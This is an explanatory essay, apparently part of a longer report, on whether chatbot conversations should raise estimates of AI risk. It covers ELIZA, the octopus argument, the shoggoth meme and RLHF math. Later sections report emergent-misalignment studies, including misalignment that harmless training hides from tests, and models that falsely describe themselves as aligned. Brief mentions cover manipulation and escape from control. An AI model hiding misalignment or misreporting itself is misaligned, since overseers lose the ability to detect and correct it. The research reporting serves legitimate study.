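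The value of this check depends on how much the user already trusted the reports. Someone who was 90% sure that the new models were as good as people claimed can multiply any other credence by at most 1/0.9, an increase of about 11%, on finding that they are. Someone who had given the claims only a 30% chance can more than triple another credence. Trying a chatbot could therefore justify a large change of mind for someone who had suspected hype, but only a small one for someone like Carlsmith.

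### Doubts about the gut

A gut feeling can be a useful check on a speculative argument. The case for AI catastrophe has many steps, and a reader may sense that one of them is wrong without being able to say which. Carlsmith grants this. He thinks that people who believe something without feeling it should stop and wonder, and he warns that those who urge others to ignore their gut may be trying to get past an important defence.

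A sceptic who relied on a gut feeling of calm about AI risk needs a reason to dismiss a later gut feeling of alarm. One possible reason is that our reactions to conversation developed among people, and may be least reliable with a machine that talks like one. But Carlsmith's earlier calm had a weakness too, because he couldn't picture what advanced AI would be like when he formed it. He adds that if he later sees a very advanced AI and feels reassured, he should also count that as evidence.

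The strength of a reaction is also a poor measure of evidence. Carlsmith's picture of the simulated town moved him although it contained almost nothing new, while people have been unmoved when AI systems reached milestones they had expected to find frightening. He suggests that an event can seem too ordinary to be the one they had feared, because it happens while they are sitting at home as usual.

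Many early estimates of AI risk may also have been poorly considered. Carlsmith imagines someone who is badgered into giving a probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. By the rule, she should have thought this change almost impossible, but she never had a considered number. Carlsmith advises people who gave such an estimate of AI risk to say "oops" and move to whatever now seems right, without keeping the new estimate low to be consistent with the old one. One reader objected that if people don't have well-defined expectations about their future beliefs, they should discuss the reasons for expecting progress instead of their future feelings.

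Deliberately bringing feelings into line with beliefs can also do harm. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to Carlsmith, was written about six months after its author came to accept both their own mortality and their views on AI on a gut level. The author reports depression, a dramatic loss of motivation to work and postponed exams. Other difficulties at the time and a history of obsessive rumination made the author unusually vulnerable, so this may not happen to most people. Carlsmith answered that how to live with such feelings is a separate question from what they reveal about the truth. The two questions overlap in this case, because the author also reports thinking less clearly. The alarm led the author to examine the arguments more closely and form somewhat better opinions about AI safety, but the author believes that on balance it made them worse at forming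 true beliefs.

### The missing fire alarm

Long before ChatGPT, Eliezer Yudkowsky had complained about people who wait to be shown a danger before they act. His 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", concerns AI that could match people across most kinds of work. The *October 2017 Newsletter* of MIRI, the research institute where he worked, quotes his warning that even in the best case, people who wait for an alarm won't act "until it's too late to help much".

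Yudkowsky explains the calm as a social effect. He cites a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people in a group look at one another to see whether it is acceptable to worry, and everyone sees calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone leave without embarrassment. He predicted that signs of advanced AI would always be arguable, like the smoke, and that nothing would serve as the alarm.

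He also doubted that experts' confident calm came from a forecast. At a conference where prominent researchers had agreed that such AI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers.

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, was more optimistic about warnings. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum discussion of his views, describes him as expecting "canaries", early signs that would leave ample time to respond. Waiting for such signs fits Carlsmith's rule only if one's current estimate already accounts for the chance that they will appear. Someone who expects such a sign within five years, and knows it would frighten them, should already be somewhat frightened.

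ChatGPT may have come closer to a fire alarm than Yudkowsky expected. Millions of people tried it and knew that others had, and within months famous researchers were saying in public that they were afraid. Some who spoke up may already have been worried for years, as Hofstadter was, and changed only what they were willing to say.

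## The case that fluent text created an illusion

Programmers have known since the 1960s that people credit a program with understanding when its replies fit the conversation. The millions of people who tried ChatGPT could have made the same mistake. Several critics argued in 2023 that the new alarm about AI risk was this mistake on a larger scale.

### ELIZA

The critics' usual example is Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from the mid-1960s. ELIZA learned nothing from data. It followed a script, a list of keywords with rules for taking a sentence apart and building a new one from the pieces. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains the rules with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". In slightly simplified form, the program does this:

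1. It reads the sentence from left to right, looks up each word in its list and finds the keyword "you".
2. It tries the templates that belong to "you". One is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits, so the program splits it into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. It applies a rebuilding rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where 3 stands for the third piece. The result is "What makes you think I hate you".

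The meaning of "hate" plays no part in this. A made-up verb would have gone into the question in the same way.

If a sentence had no keyword, the program printed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or reused something it had saved. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a young woman mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. It asks this because it found no keyword, though the question reads like a therapist's insight. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, says that any other continuity a reader notices is an illusion, because every other reply responds only to the line before it.

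The script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption is the patient's own, whether or not it is true.

Weizenbaum had hoped that explaining ELIZA would dispel the illusion. When someone explains such a program plainly, he wrote in 1966, "its magic crumbles away". But his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences to it. Weizenbaum (1966) also reports that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He warned that people might come to trust a computer's judgement because the illusion of understanding was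 so easy to create.

Weizenbaum grew more troubled by people's reactions to ELIZA over time. His 1976 book, quoted in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), says that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Bender (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence*, an Oxford encyclopedia article, that professional psychologists talked excitedly about using the program to give more people access to psychotherapy.

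The story of the secretary is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. She may not have wanted her employer to read what she typed, as many people would feel about a diary. Weizenbaum also told new users to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never to drop the pretence, so those who treated ELIZA as a therapist were partly following instructions. When they stepped out of the role, the replies quickly got worse, and he thought users would not defend the illusion "against all odds". The sample conversation isn't an exact record. The Eliza Archaeology project found hand-edited versions in MIT's archives and thinks Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations.

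*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research on how people and machines converse, including how people interpret and misinterpret what they read, and never meant to invent a chatbot. ELIZA served that purpose well because it showed that people can feel understood by a program that doesn't understand them.

Feeling understood by a machine is weak evidence of what it can do. But another machine that produces the same feeling may still be far more capable than ELIZA. In 1966, Weizenbaum proposed a better test, whether a program could draw valid conclusions from what a person told it. ELIZA could not, because it discarded nearly everything its users typed. Hinton's test, whether a machine could explain a joke, is closer to Weizenbaum's than to the secretary's conversation with ELIZA.

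### The octopus

In 1995, Hofstadter defined the ELIZA effect as a readiness to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols" produced by computers. His simplest example was a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU". Hardly anyone thinks the machine is grateful, but he believed that subtler cases fooled AI researchers too. A program might seem to understand the analogy between an atom and the solar system when it was only matching labels such as "sun" and "planet", which its programmers could have replaced with meaningless letters.

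Hofstadter's definition leaves open how much understanding is warranted. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, tried to answer this for programs that learn only from text. They distinguished form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which they defined as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in the language and I is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. M contains each pair of an expression and an intent it can convey, such as the words "close the door" and the wish for someone to close it. Most intents concern something outside language. A program that learns from text alone is given the expressions but not the intents, so Bender and Koller argued that it could not learn which intents go with which expressions.

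They illustrated this with a story that Weil (2023) retells in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a New York Magazine profile of Bender. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is excellent at finding patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. Eventually it starts answering in B's place, and A doesn't notice.

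In the original paper, A then invents a catapult for coconuts, sends B the instructions and asks for an opinion. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is. But B often praised A's earlier inventions, so the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" and A is satisfied. Bender and Koller comment that A alone gave this reply its meaning. Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to use them in self-defence. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are and cannot help.

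The catapult example shows how an illusion of understanding can arise, and ELIZA is good evidence that this happens. The bear example comes with a prediction that a system that attaches no meaning to words will fail when someone needs a useful answer to a new problem. This prediction is easier to doubt, because a chatbot's training text contains a great deal of advice about bears, whereas the octopus has only overheard two people chatting. A model could combine pieces of that advice into instructions that save A's life, even if it attached no meaning to the words. If a system can give useful help without understanding, it can also give dangerous help.

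Christopher Manning, who directs Stanford's AI laboratory, thinks the definition is too narrow. According to Weil, he argued in a paper that a word's meaning comes down to where people use it, which would imply that the octopus has learned at least some of what "coconut" means. But when Weil asked him how he defines meaning, he answered, "Honestly, I think that's difficult." Manning has a financial interest in the technology, as a partner in a firm that invests in AI start-ups. He also admitted that his case for a revolution in language was not very formal: "This just sort of manifests; it just hits you." A critic could cite that remark as strong evidence that encountering fluent text had persuaded him, although Manning has studied language for decades and knows how the models work.

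### Three charges against the alarmed

Critics in 2023 accused chatbot users of seeing feelings where there were none, overrating the machines' intelligence and imagining that the machines had goals. All three charges appear in *Stop Treating AI Models Like People*, by Sasha Luccioni, then a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised neural networks. They called the error "overattribution" and compared chatbot users with people who see a face in the Moon, or who watch two triangles moving on a screen and think one is chasing the other.

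#### Feelings

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had made the charge about feelings in 2022. They had led Google's AI ethics team, and both lost their jobs after writing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with Bender and others. The paper defines a stochastic parrot as a system that strings words together according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. When Lemoine announced that LaMDA was sentient, Gebru and Mitchell wrote in the Washington Post that they had warned Google that people might come to believe this.

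Luccioni and Marcus add that there is no point in asking a chatbot about itself, because it may produce the claim that it understands language and, a minute later, the opposite claim.

*The Prompt Box is a Minefield*, an essay about Bing's chatbot in the newsletter The Convivial Society, sets aside the question of sentience but still treats the illusion as harmful. It warns that lonely people may find it hard to resist the impression that someone is listening. When the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, cut off erotic conversations in early 2023, one user compared it to losing a best friend.

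Bostrom's argument about AI catastrophe would apply even to a machine that felt nothing, so critics could be completely right that Lemoine mistook fluent text for evidence of feelings without giving anyone a reason to lower their estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe.

#### Intelligence

The charge that users overrated the machines' intelligence is more relevant, because Bengio and Hinton had both come to expect very capable machines sooner. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus inserted his own replies into the transcript of Hinton's October 2023 interview with CBS. He disputed Hinton's claims that chatbots understand and are intelligent, and listed errors that chatbots make. A chatbot could learn that Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Pfeiffer and fail to infer that she is his mother. Another wrote that two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound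 of bricks.

In the programme, Hinton gave GPT-4 a riddle. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. He wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. This is the kind of valid conclusion that Weizenbaum had asked for. Marcus did not dispute the answer, but he complained of confirmation bias, because the programme showed a success and none of the many failures that other researchers had published.

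Marcus's best example of someone too easily impressed is the interviewer Scott Pelley. Google's chatbot Bard wrote Pelley a moving story from the words "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn", and he said it left him almost speechless. Marcus pointed out that those six words are a famous short story, with about 21 million Google results. Pelley had apparently credited Bard with much that other people had invented.

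Hinton and Marcus also disagreed about whether predicting the next word requires understanding. Hinton said a system has to understand a sentence to predict how it continues. Marcus answered that someone with a huge collection of Ancient Greek could find the most similar sentence and copy what came next, without understanding any Greek. But Marcus conceded that language models do more than look things up. Hinton's claim was also about very accurate prediction, where copying from a similar sentence is least likely to be enough.

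Marcus's list of errors would not have surprised Bengio, who had looked for failures himself and come away more impressed. The list shows that the chatbots of 2023 were unreliable. It is weaker evidence against a forecast, because a forecaster also has to consider how fast the errors are disappearing.

#### Goals and agency

Weil asked Bender how people should react to Bing's chatbot telling Roose what it could hack and destroy. Bender said they could treat the chatbot as an agent with ill will, which she called the Terminator fantasy. She said they could instead notice that the technology encourages people to imagine such an agent, and ask why companies design it that way.

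Bender's 2026 article explains why people find this illusion hard to resist. Readers use what they know about the writer, as well as the words, to work out what that person must have wanted to convey. To make sense of language, she writes, "we have to imagine a mind behind the text". People do this by reflex, so they do it with chatbots too, and a chatbot's use of "I" and its turn-taking strengthen the impression of a mind.

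Bender's explanation fits Roose's unease well, since he knew that Bing had no mind and still lost sleep. It also suggests that expertise doesn't stop the reflex to see agency in fluent text. But people can have that reflex without believing the impression it produces, just as someone who has measured two lines in an optical illusion can rely on the ruler even though the lines still look unequal. The explanation therefore accounts for an impression of agency better than for a considered estimate of risk, unless the person never checked the impression against anything else.

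Luccioni and Marcus give two examples of experienced people who talked as though chatbots had an agent inside. Senator Murphy claimed that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself chemistry, and Hinton had tweeted that reinforcement learning from human feedback is "just parenting for a supernaturally precocious child". The tweet is good evidence that Hinton described chatbots in human terms, but his argument that AI systems would seek control as a subgoal doesn't depend on describing them that way.

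Marcus shows that a person can deny that there is an agent inside a chatbot and still be alarmed about AI. He signed the pause letter in March 2023. That spring, he and Luccioni wrote that treating AI models like people leads others to think them capable of manipulation, "which they are not". By October he agreed with Hinton that AI systems would be able to manipulate people, and said that some already had. He wrote that they wouldn't need to understand Machiavelli if they could parrot the right passages. He also thought machines might escape human control because they don't know what they are doing. He worried much more about bad actors than about machines that want to take over, but granted that nobody could fully rule out such a takeover.

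### The reply to the pause letter

The pause letter cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, but none of the four researchers named on the paper signed the letter. On 31 March 2023 the four, Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, published a reply through DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify machine-made text and images, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed those proposals. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds".

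They argued that the harms of AI come from what people and companies do with it, and are already happening. They named worker exploitation, data taken without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose how they build their systems and to hold them responsible for the results. They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

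Part of this reply is about facts, because the phrase "digital minds" would be misleading if the systems only mimic language. The rest is about where public attention should go. A government could accept all the reply's complaints about workers and data and still think that future systems might escape control. The complaint about attention is strongest if worrying about one kind of harm leaves people less worried about another, as Elke Weber's research on farmers suggests it may.

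Bender's 2026 article also cites work by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres on the ideology behind the goal of building human-level AI. They trace that goal to overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those movements to twentieth-century eugenics.

Ideology is a different explanation from the ELIZA effect, and each fits some people better than others. Bostrom published his argument years before fluent chatbots existed, so ideology might explain why someone accepted the argument from his book, but ChatGPT can't. The ELIZA effect is a more plausible explanation for people like Pelley, who encountered a chatbot with no theory of what it might do. A critic could use both explanations, but would have to say which people each one covers.

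#### Bender's position in 2026

Bender was no less critical in 2026. She writes that today's chatbots are more complex than ELIZA but still fundamentally manipulate only linguistic form, and she calls AI a "parlor trick". In her view, because companies sell very different products under the name AI, an impressive conversation with a chatbot lends credibility to other products, such as software marketed as able to predict crime.

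She also objects to the way developers usually infer a general capability, such as reasoning, from a model's score on a limited set of test questions. She argues that this inference is unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its correct answers, because the system may be producing likely words that the testers interpret as reasoning. She cites a study by Deborah Raji and colleagues of documented AI failures, which found that people who write about or regulate AI often assume, without good evidence, that it works as its sellers claim.

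This is a strong reason to test systems more rigorously, but the demand for a theory seems too strict. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone could explain how. Similarly, people can check whether a program writes working software by giving it new tasks and running the results. Such tests can't easily show how the program will behave in situations unlike those tested, which is a serious gap in the evidence for calling the systems either safe or intelligent.

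### Whether the mechanism rules out a mind

Many critics argue that a chatbot is just predicting the next word, or just multiplying matrices, so it has nothing that words such as "belief" or "goal" could describe. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls this an architectural redundancy argument and thinks it reaches its conclusion too quickly.

His reply uses the work of the vision scientist David Marr, who argued that one can usually describe an information-processing system at several levels without the descriptions contradicting each other. To explain how people detect temperature, for example, a scientist can describe the purpose of the ability (noticing when it is too hot or too cold), the procedure (comparing signals from warm and cold sensors), or the nerves that carry the signals. If a complete account of the mechanism were enough to rule out beliefs, a complete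 account of the brain would rule them out in people.

Shevlin doesn't conclude that chatbots have minds. He sets aside whether they are conscious and whether their internal states are really about anything, the question the octopus raises. But he makes a useful distinction between deep and shallow mental concepts. Deep concepts depend on a particular mechanism. Nausea, for example, involves specific bodily functions that a chatbot lacks. Shallow concepts depend mostly on patterns of behaviour. People say that a colleague who keeps buying lottery tickets wants to win, without knowing anything about the colleague's neurons.

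On this view, the critics have a stronger case about feelings than about goals. Pain and emotion probably depend on a system's inner workings, so knowing how a chatbot works is a good reason to doubt that it has them. Wanting may require only consistent behaviour. The arguments of Bostrom and Russell need only this kind of wanting, in which a system reliably steers towards some outcome.

Shevlin also warns against relying on a chatbot's descriptions of itself, which can be plainly false. When the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a vending machine business, Claude wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

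### Role play

In 2023, Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, and two colleagues proposed a middle position, which is to think of a chatbot as playing a part. A user can then say that the character wants something or is lying, and predict its next lines, without supposing that the model itself wants anything. In a passage quoted by Shevlin, they say this lets people use ordinary psychological words "without falling into the trap of anthropomorphism".

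A chatbot's role is less fixed than an actor's. Shanahan and his colleagues imagine a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. Unlike a human player, the model need not have chosen one at the start. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. Similarly, a conversation may be consistent with many characters at once, and each new line narrows the possibilities.

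This explains Bing's replies to Roose well, since his questions about a shadow self invited a character familiar from science fiction. It also explains why LaMDA could write as a lonely person when talking to Lemoine and as a dialogue program when talking to a journalist.

Shevlin sees two difficulties. The practical one is that companies design companion chatbots to weaken users' awareness that the character is invented, which novels don't do, and a user may not be able to maintain that awareness for months. The second is with the comparison to an actor, whose character sounds angry because a real person intends it to. If the model has no intentions, something else has to explain why the character stays consistent, takes in new information and cooperates with other systems. Training on human writing explains some of this, but Shevlin thinks it explains early models, which drifted between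 voices, better than recent assistants, which have stable personalities, search the web and carry out tasks. Shanahan's group also recognised the problem of the missing actor.

Shanahan and his colleagues argue that a chatbot can do real harm even if it is only playing a role. They point out that someone tricked by a chatbot into sending real money to a real bank account would take little comfort from learning that it was role-playing. Similarly, if developers let a model send emails and run programs while it played a character determined to survive, it could do what that character would do without itself wanting to survive. The harm would depend on how competently it played the part.

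## The picture of a monster behind a smiley face

Some people who feared AI used a cartoon to warn against trusting a chatbot's manner. It shows a many-eyed monster called a shoggoth behind a small smiley face. The monster stands for a language model, and the smiley face for the friendliness its developers train into it. On this view, a chatbot's politeness is evidence of little except the last part of its training.

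### From Lovecraft to the New York Times

Shoggoths come from *At the Mountains of Madness*, a horror story H. P. Lovecraft wrote in 1931. They are huge, shapeless creatures that an ancient species in Antarctica bred as servants, and they eventually destroyed their masters' civilisation. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, describes ways they resemble language models. The shoggoths took instructions in language, though it is unclear what language meant to them, and they could fill any role. Long after their masters have gone, they still imitate their masters' voices and clumsily copy their art. But the Lovecraft scholar S. T. Joshi told CNBC that the parallels with AI were "not very exact".

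Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, trace the comparison to 2015, when a Reddit user saw a shoggoth in a picture that a Google neural network had generated. The user was commenting on how the picture looked, while the later cartoon was about the model itself.

The Twitter user @TetraspaceWest posted the first version of the picture on 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, according to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*. It was a rough Microsoft Paint drawing of two matching creatures with tentacles. One was labelled "GPT-3". The other wore a smiling mask and was labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). @TetraspaceWest was replying to someone who had written that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3 and so had modified it to be understandable.

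Goujon and Ricci report that the artist described the subject as an "incomprehensible-eldritch-horror". A commenter on the LessWrong essay says the artist agreed that RLHF merely masks an alien nature. The drawing therefore seems to have been more about how little people understand these models than about whether the models are hostile.

The original picture got about 600 likes in two months. On 5 February 2023 another user, @anthrupad, posted a more elaborate version that labelled the stages of training. Later that month Elon Musk tweeted a shoggoth that got 72,000 likes before he deleted it. In March Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used @anthrupad's picture to explain how developers train language models, in a thread with nearly 700,000 views.

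Kevin Roose's New York Times article about the meme appeared on 30 May, the same day as the extinction statement. Farrell and Shalizi recount in *Behold the AI shoggoth* that a friend in the industry had congratulated Roose on "glimpsing the shoggoth" after his conversation with Bing. Goujon and Ricci counted Twitter posts about shoggoths and AI, and found that they rose steeply from February and were already falling when Roose's article briefly revived them. So the image had spread among people who followed AI before most newspaper readers heard of it.

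### The body, the face and the smile

In @anthrupad's version the monster's body is the base model, a small human face is supervised fine-tuning, and a smiley ball is RLHF.

The base model learns only to predict the next token, and its error on each one is:

error = −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

With natural logarithms, a model that gives the right token a 50% chance has an error of 0.69, and one that gives it a 1% chance has an error of 4.61. The same rule applies to a physics paper, a threat or a quarrel on a forum. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that a model trained this way has no built-in preference for truthful, useful or inoffensive language.

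*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, shows how a base model continues a prompt. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the text as if it were part of a web page instead of answering a question. It supplied George W. Bush, followed by the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a list of dated news items.

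Supervised fine-tuning usually uses the same measure of error on a much smaller set of example conversations. After this stage, the model is far more likely to continue a question with a helpful reply than with a list of news items.

RLHF changes what the developers reward, which is now a high score from a second model. Those scores have to predict which of two replies people will prefer, and a common formula is:

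chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 points more than B, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. When developers tune the chatbot for higher scores, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. If this worked perfectly, the probability of each reply would be proportional to:

old probability × e^(score / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model would answer an insult rudely 80% of the time and politely 20%, and the polite reply scores 2 and the rude one 0. The polite reply's share rises to 65% when β is 1, and to 93% when the penalty is weaker, with β at 0.5. The rude reply becomes rarer but never impossible. Real training follows the formula only roughly, but this is a good technical argument for drawing the smile as a mask.

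### The same warning with a monster added

People who share the cartoon are giving much the same advice as Weizenbaum and Bender, which is not to assume that a chatbot is like a human because it talks like one. In a comment on the Lovecraft essay, a member of the team that runs LessWrong writes that colleagues say "shoggoth" instead of "LLM". The commenter explains that saying "I asked Claude" encourages a more human picture of the model.

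Sceptics can use the image too. Willison (2025) quotes Colin Fraser, who describes a chat with Claude as a fictional transcript that the user and the model write together: "But Claude is fake. The Shoggoth is real." Fraser's shoggoth produces text by rolling weighted dice, which makes it close to a stochastic parrot.

Bender thinks readers imagine a mind behind the text when there is none, whereas the cartoon replaces the human mind with an alien creature. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) objects that the cartoon is dehumanising and still anthropomorphises the model, because it places the model at the bad end of a scale of human features. It calls the metaphor an expression of "visceral aversion". Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, are happy to call language models monsters, but argue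 that markets and bureaucracies are much older monsters of a similar kind.

The historian Antoinette Burton argues in *The Octopus is Back* (2024) that the image caught on because an octopus suggests both an otherworldly intelligence and a fast, stealthy creature whose tentacles let it master a vast territory. Bender and Koller had also chosen an octopus, though theirs was clever without being menacing.

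The cartoon also gives people something to picture, which Carlsmith lacked when he tried to imagine "nano-bots". But tentacles and eyes are not evidence of what a model will do. If the monster were replaced with a library catalogue, every label for the stages of training would still be correct. One LessWrong commenter thought the analogy offered no particular insight and "just has high memetic fitness". The likes and views show that people enjoyed the picture, but not whether it changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

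### Is anything behind the mask?

The word "mask" is misleading about how training works. Fine-tuning and RLHF normally adjust the same weights that produce all of the model's text, so no separate part produces the friendly behaviour, and no untouched base model remains underneath. The metaphor could still describe behaviour accurately if older tendencies survive the adjustments and an unusual prompt can bring them out.

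In March 2023 a LessWrong user called Robert_AIZI raised a different objection in *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* He compared the cartoon to a shell game in which the victim guesses which shell hides the ball after the swindler has removed it. A model can play a friendly assistant or a shoggoth, but he saw no reason to think either was its real self. He proposed picturing the model as "a giant pile of masks" instead. If he is right, the character that declared its love for Roose was another mask, no truer than the polite one, and not a glimpse of the shoggoth.

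A commenter replied that the shoggoth is whatever does the predicting, not a character. The commenter imagined an agent that moves balls so that they obey Newton's laws. Someone could arrange the balls to simulate a creature that wants to conquer the ball world, or one that wants only a pint of chocolate ice cream. The agent moving the balls would have the same goal in both cases.

Robert_AIZI answered that training a model to predict text doesn't mean it will pursue prediction as a goal. Another commenter then distinguished two senses of "goal". In the weak sense, a system has a goal if its behaviour reliably produces some result. In the strong sense, it represents the goal internally and chooses actions by comparing that representation with what it perceives. A language model plainly has predicting text as a goal in the weak sense. When Robert_AIZI asked for evidence of something more,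 a third commenter argued that a clever process for choosing characters would be more efficient than a dumb one, but admitted that this was not decisive.

*No, really, it predicts next tokens*, also on LessWrong, argues that the thing under the mask is a predictor, not well described as an alien actress or a shoggoth. The post accepts that such a system can still be dangerous, and Shanahan's account of role play also implies that the risk doesn't depend on there being a monster under the mask.

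### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, Lambert asks whether the later stages of training conceal a stable agent, select one of many characters the model can already play, or build a default character in a system with no single self. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments that bear on this question.

In the best-known study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports the rates as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The second figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was. When Betley's team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course,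 the broader misbehaviour largely disappeared. It seems to have depended on what the code implied about its author's intentions.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, in models that had never had safety training. So it can't only be safety training coming undone, though it could look like the mask slipping. The paper also found a pattern of internal activity, which it called a "toxic persona", in every misaligned model it examined. Some models that reason in writing produced reasoning that described them as playing a "bad boy persona".

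Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar patterns in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single pattern could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting single patterns could return misaligned models almost to normal. Fine-tuning models on human-written documents linked to these patterns did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did. If the monster were simply the mass of unpleasant things people have written, training on more of that writing should have brought it out. The result fits better with the idea that a model trained on replies learns what sort of character is replying.

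*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* further supports the selection view, though it studied only one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Harmful training in four unrelated subjects drew on the same small set of internal directions, which existed before that training began. However, the model had already had assistant training, so the experiment can't show whether the directions came from pretraining (the monster) or assistant training (the smiley face).

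The character that emerges is sometimes hard to recognize as a villain. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on six kinds of bad material, including insecure code and risky financial advice. Some of the models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, but others identified themselves as aligned AI systems, so asking the model about itself was a poor test, as it had been with LaMDA.

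There is some evidence that friendly behaviour can hide a problem. The 2025 study reversed emergent misalignment with a small amount of harmless training, even when it was unrelated to safety. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises later work by Dubiński and colleagues in which harmless training hid the misalignment from general tests and left it intact on prompts that resembled the original harmful material. Of these results, this one is closest to the picture of a monster behind a smiley face, although the researchers had created the misalignment themselves.

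### The assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic turn the selection view into a general account. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, someone using a chatbot is dealing with something like a character in a story. The paper recommends adding examples of good AI characters to the training text. It also recommends reasoning about the Assistant in human terms, which both the ELIZA critics and the people who shared the cartoon would have advised against.

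How far to trust that recommendation depends on how much of the model's behavior the character explains. *The persona selection model* describes views ranging from the masked shoggoth, in which an outer agent can use the Assistant as a puppet for its own purposes, to one in which the model is like a neutral operating system running a simulation that the Assistant lives in. The experiments on emergent misalignment show that training can strengthen or weaken characters, which is consistent with both views, but they were not designed to detect an outer agent.

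If the model is a neutral operating system, a chatbot user can treat a long record of decent behaviour as fair evidence of how the Assistant will behave in similar situations. But if there is an outer agent, the same record may show only that behaving well has suited that agent so far.

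## Did conversation move beliefs more than reading?

Between June and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction. AI Impacts asked again in October 2023, when researchers had had almost a year to talk to chatbots. If those conversations had raised estimates across the field, the 2023 estimates should have been higher.

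### Researchers before and after ChatGPT

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the second survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. In both years, Grace's group asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. Each respondent gave three dates with a probability for each. The group fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

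The average curve from 2022 reached 50% in 2060. The 2023 curve reached it in 2047, 13 years earlier. Between 2016 and 2022 that date had moved by only one year.

Estimates of extinction risk hardly moved. Two questions asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A third asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run outcomes.

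| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
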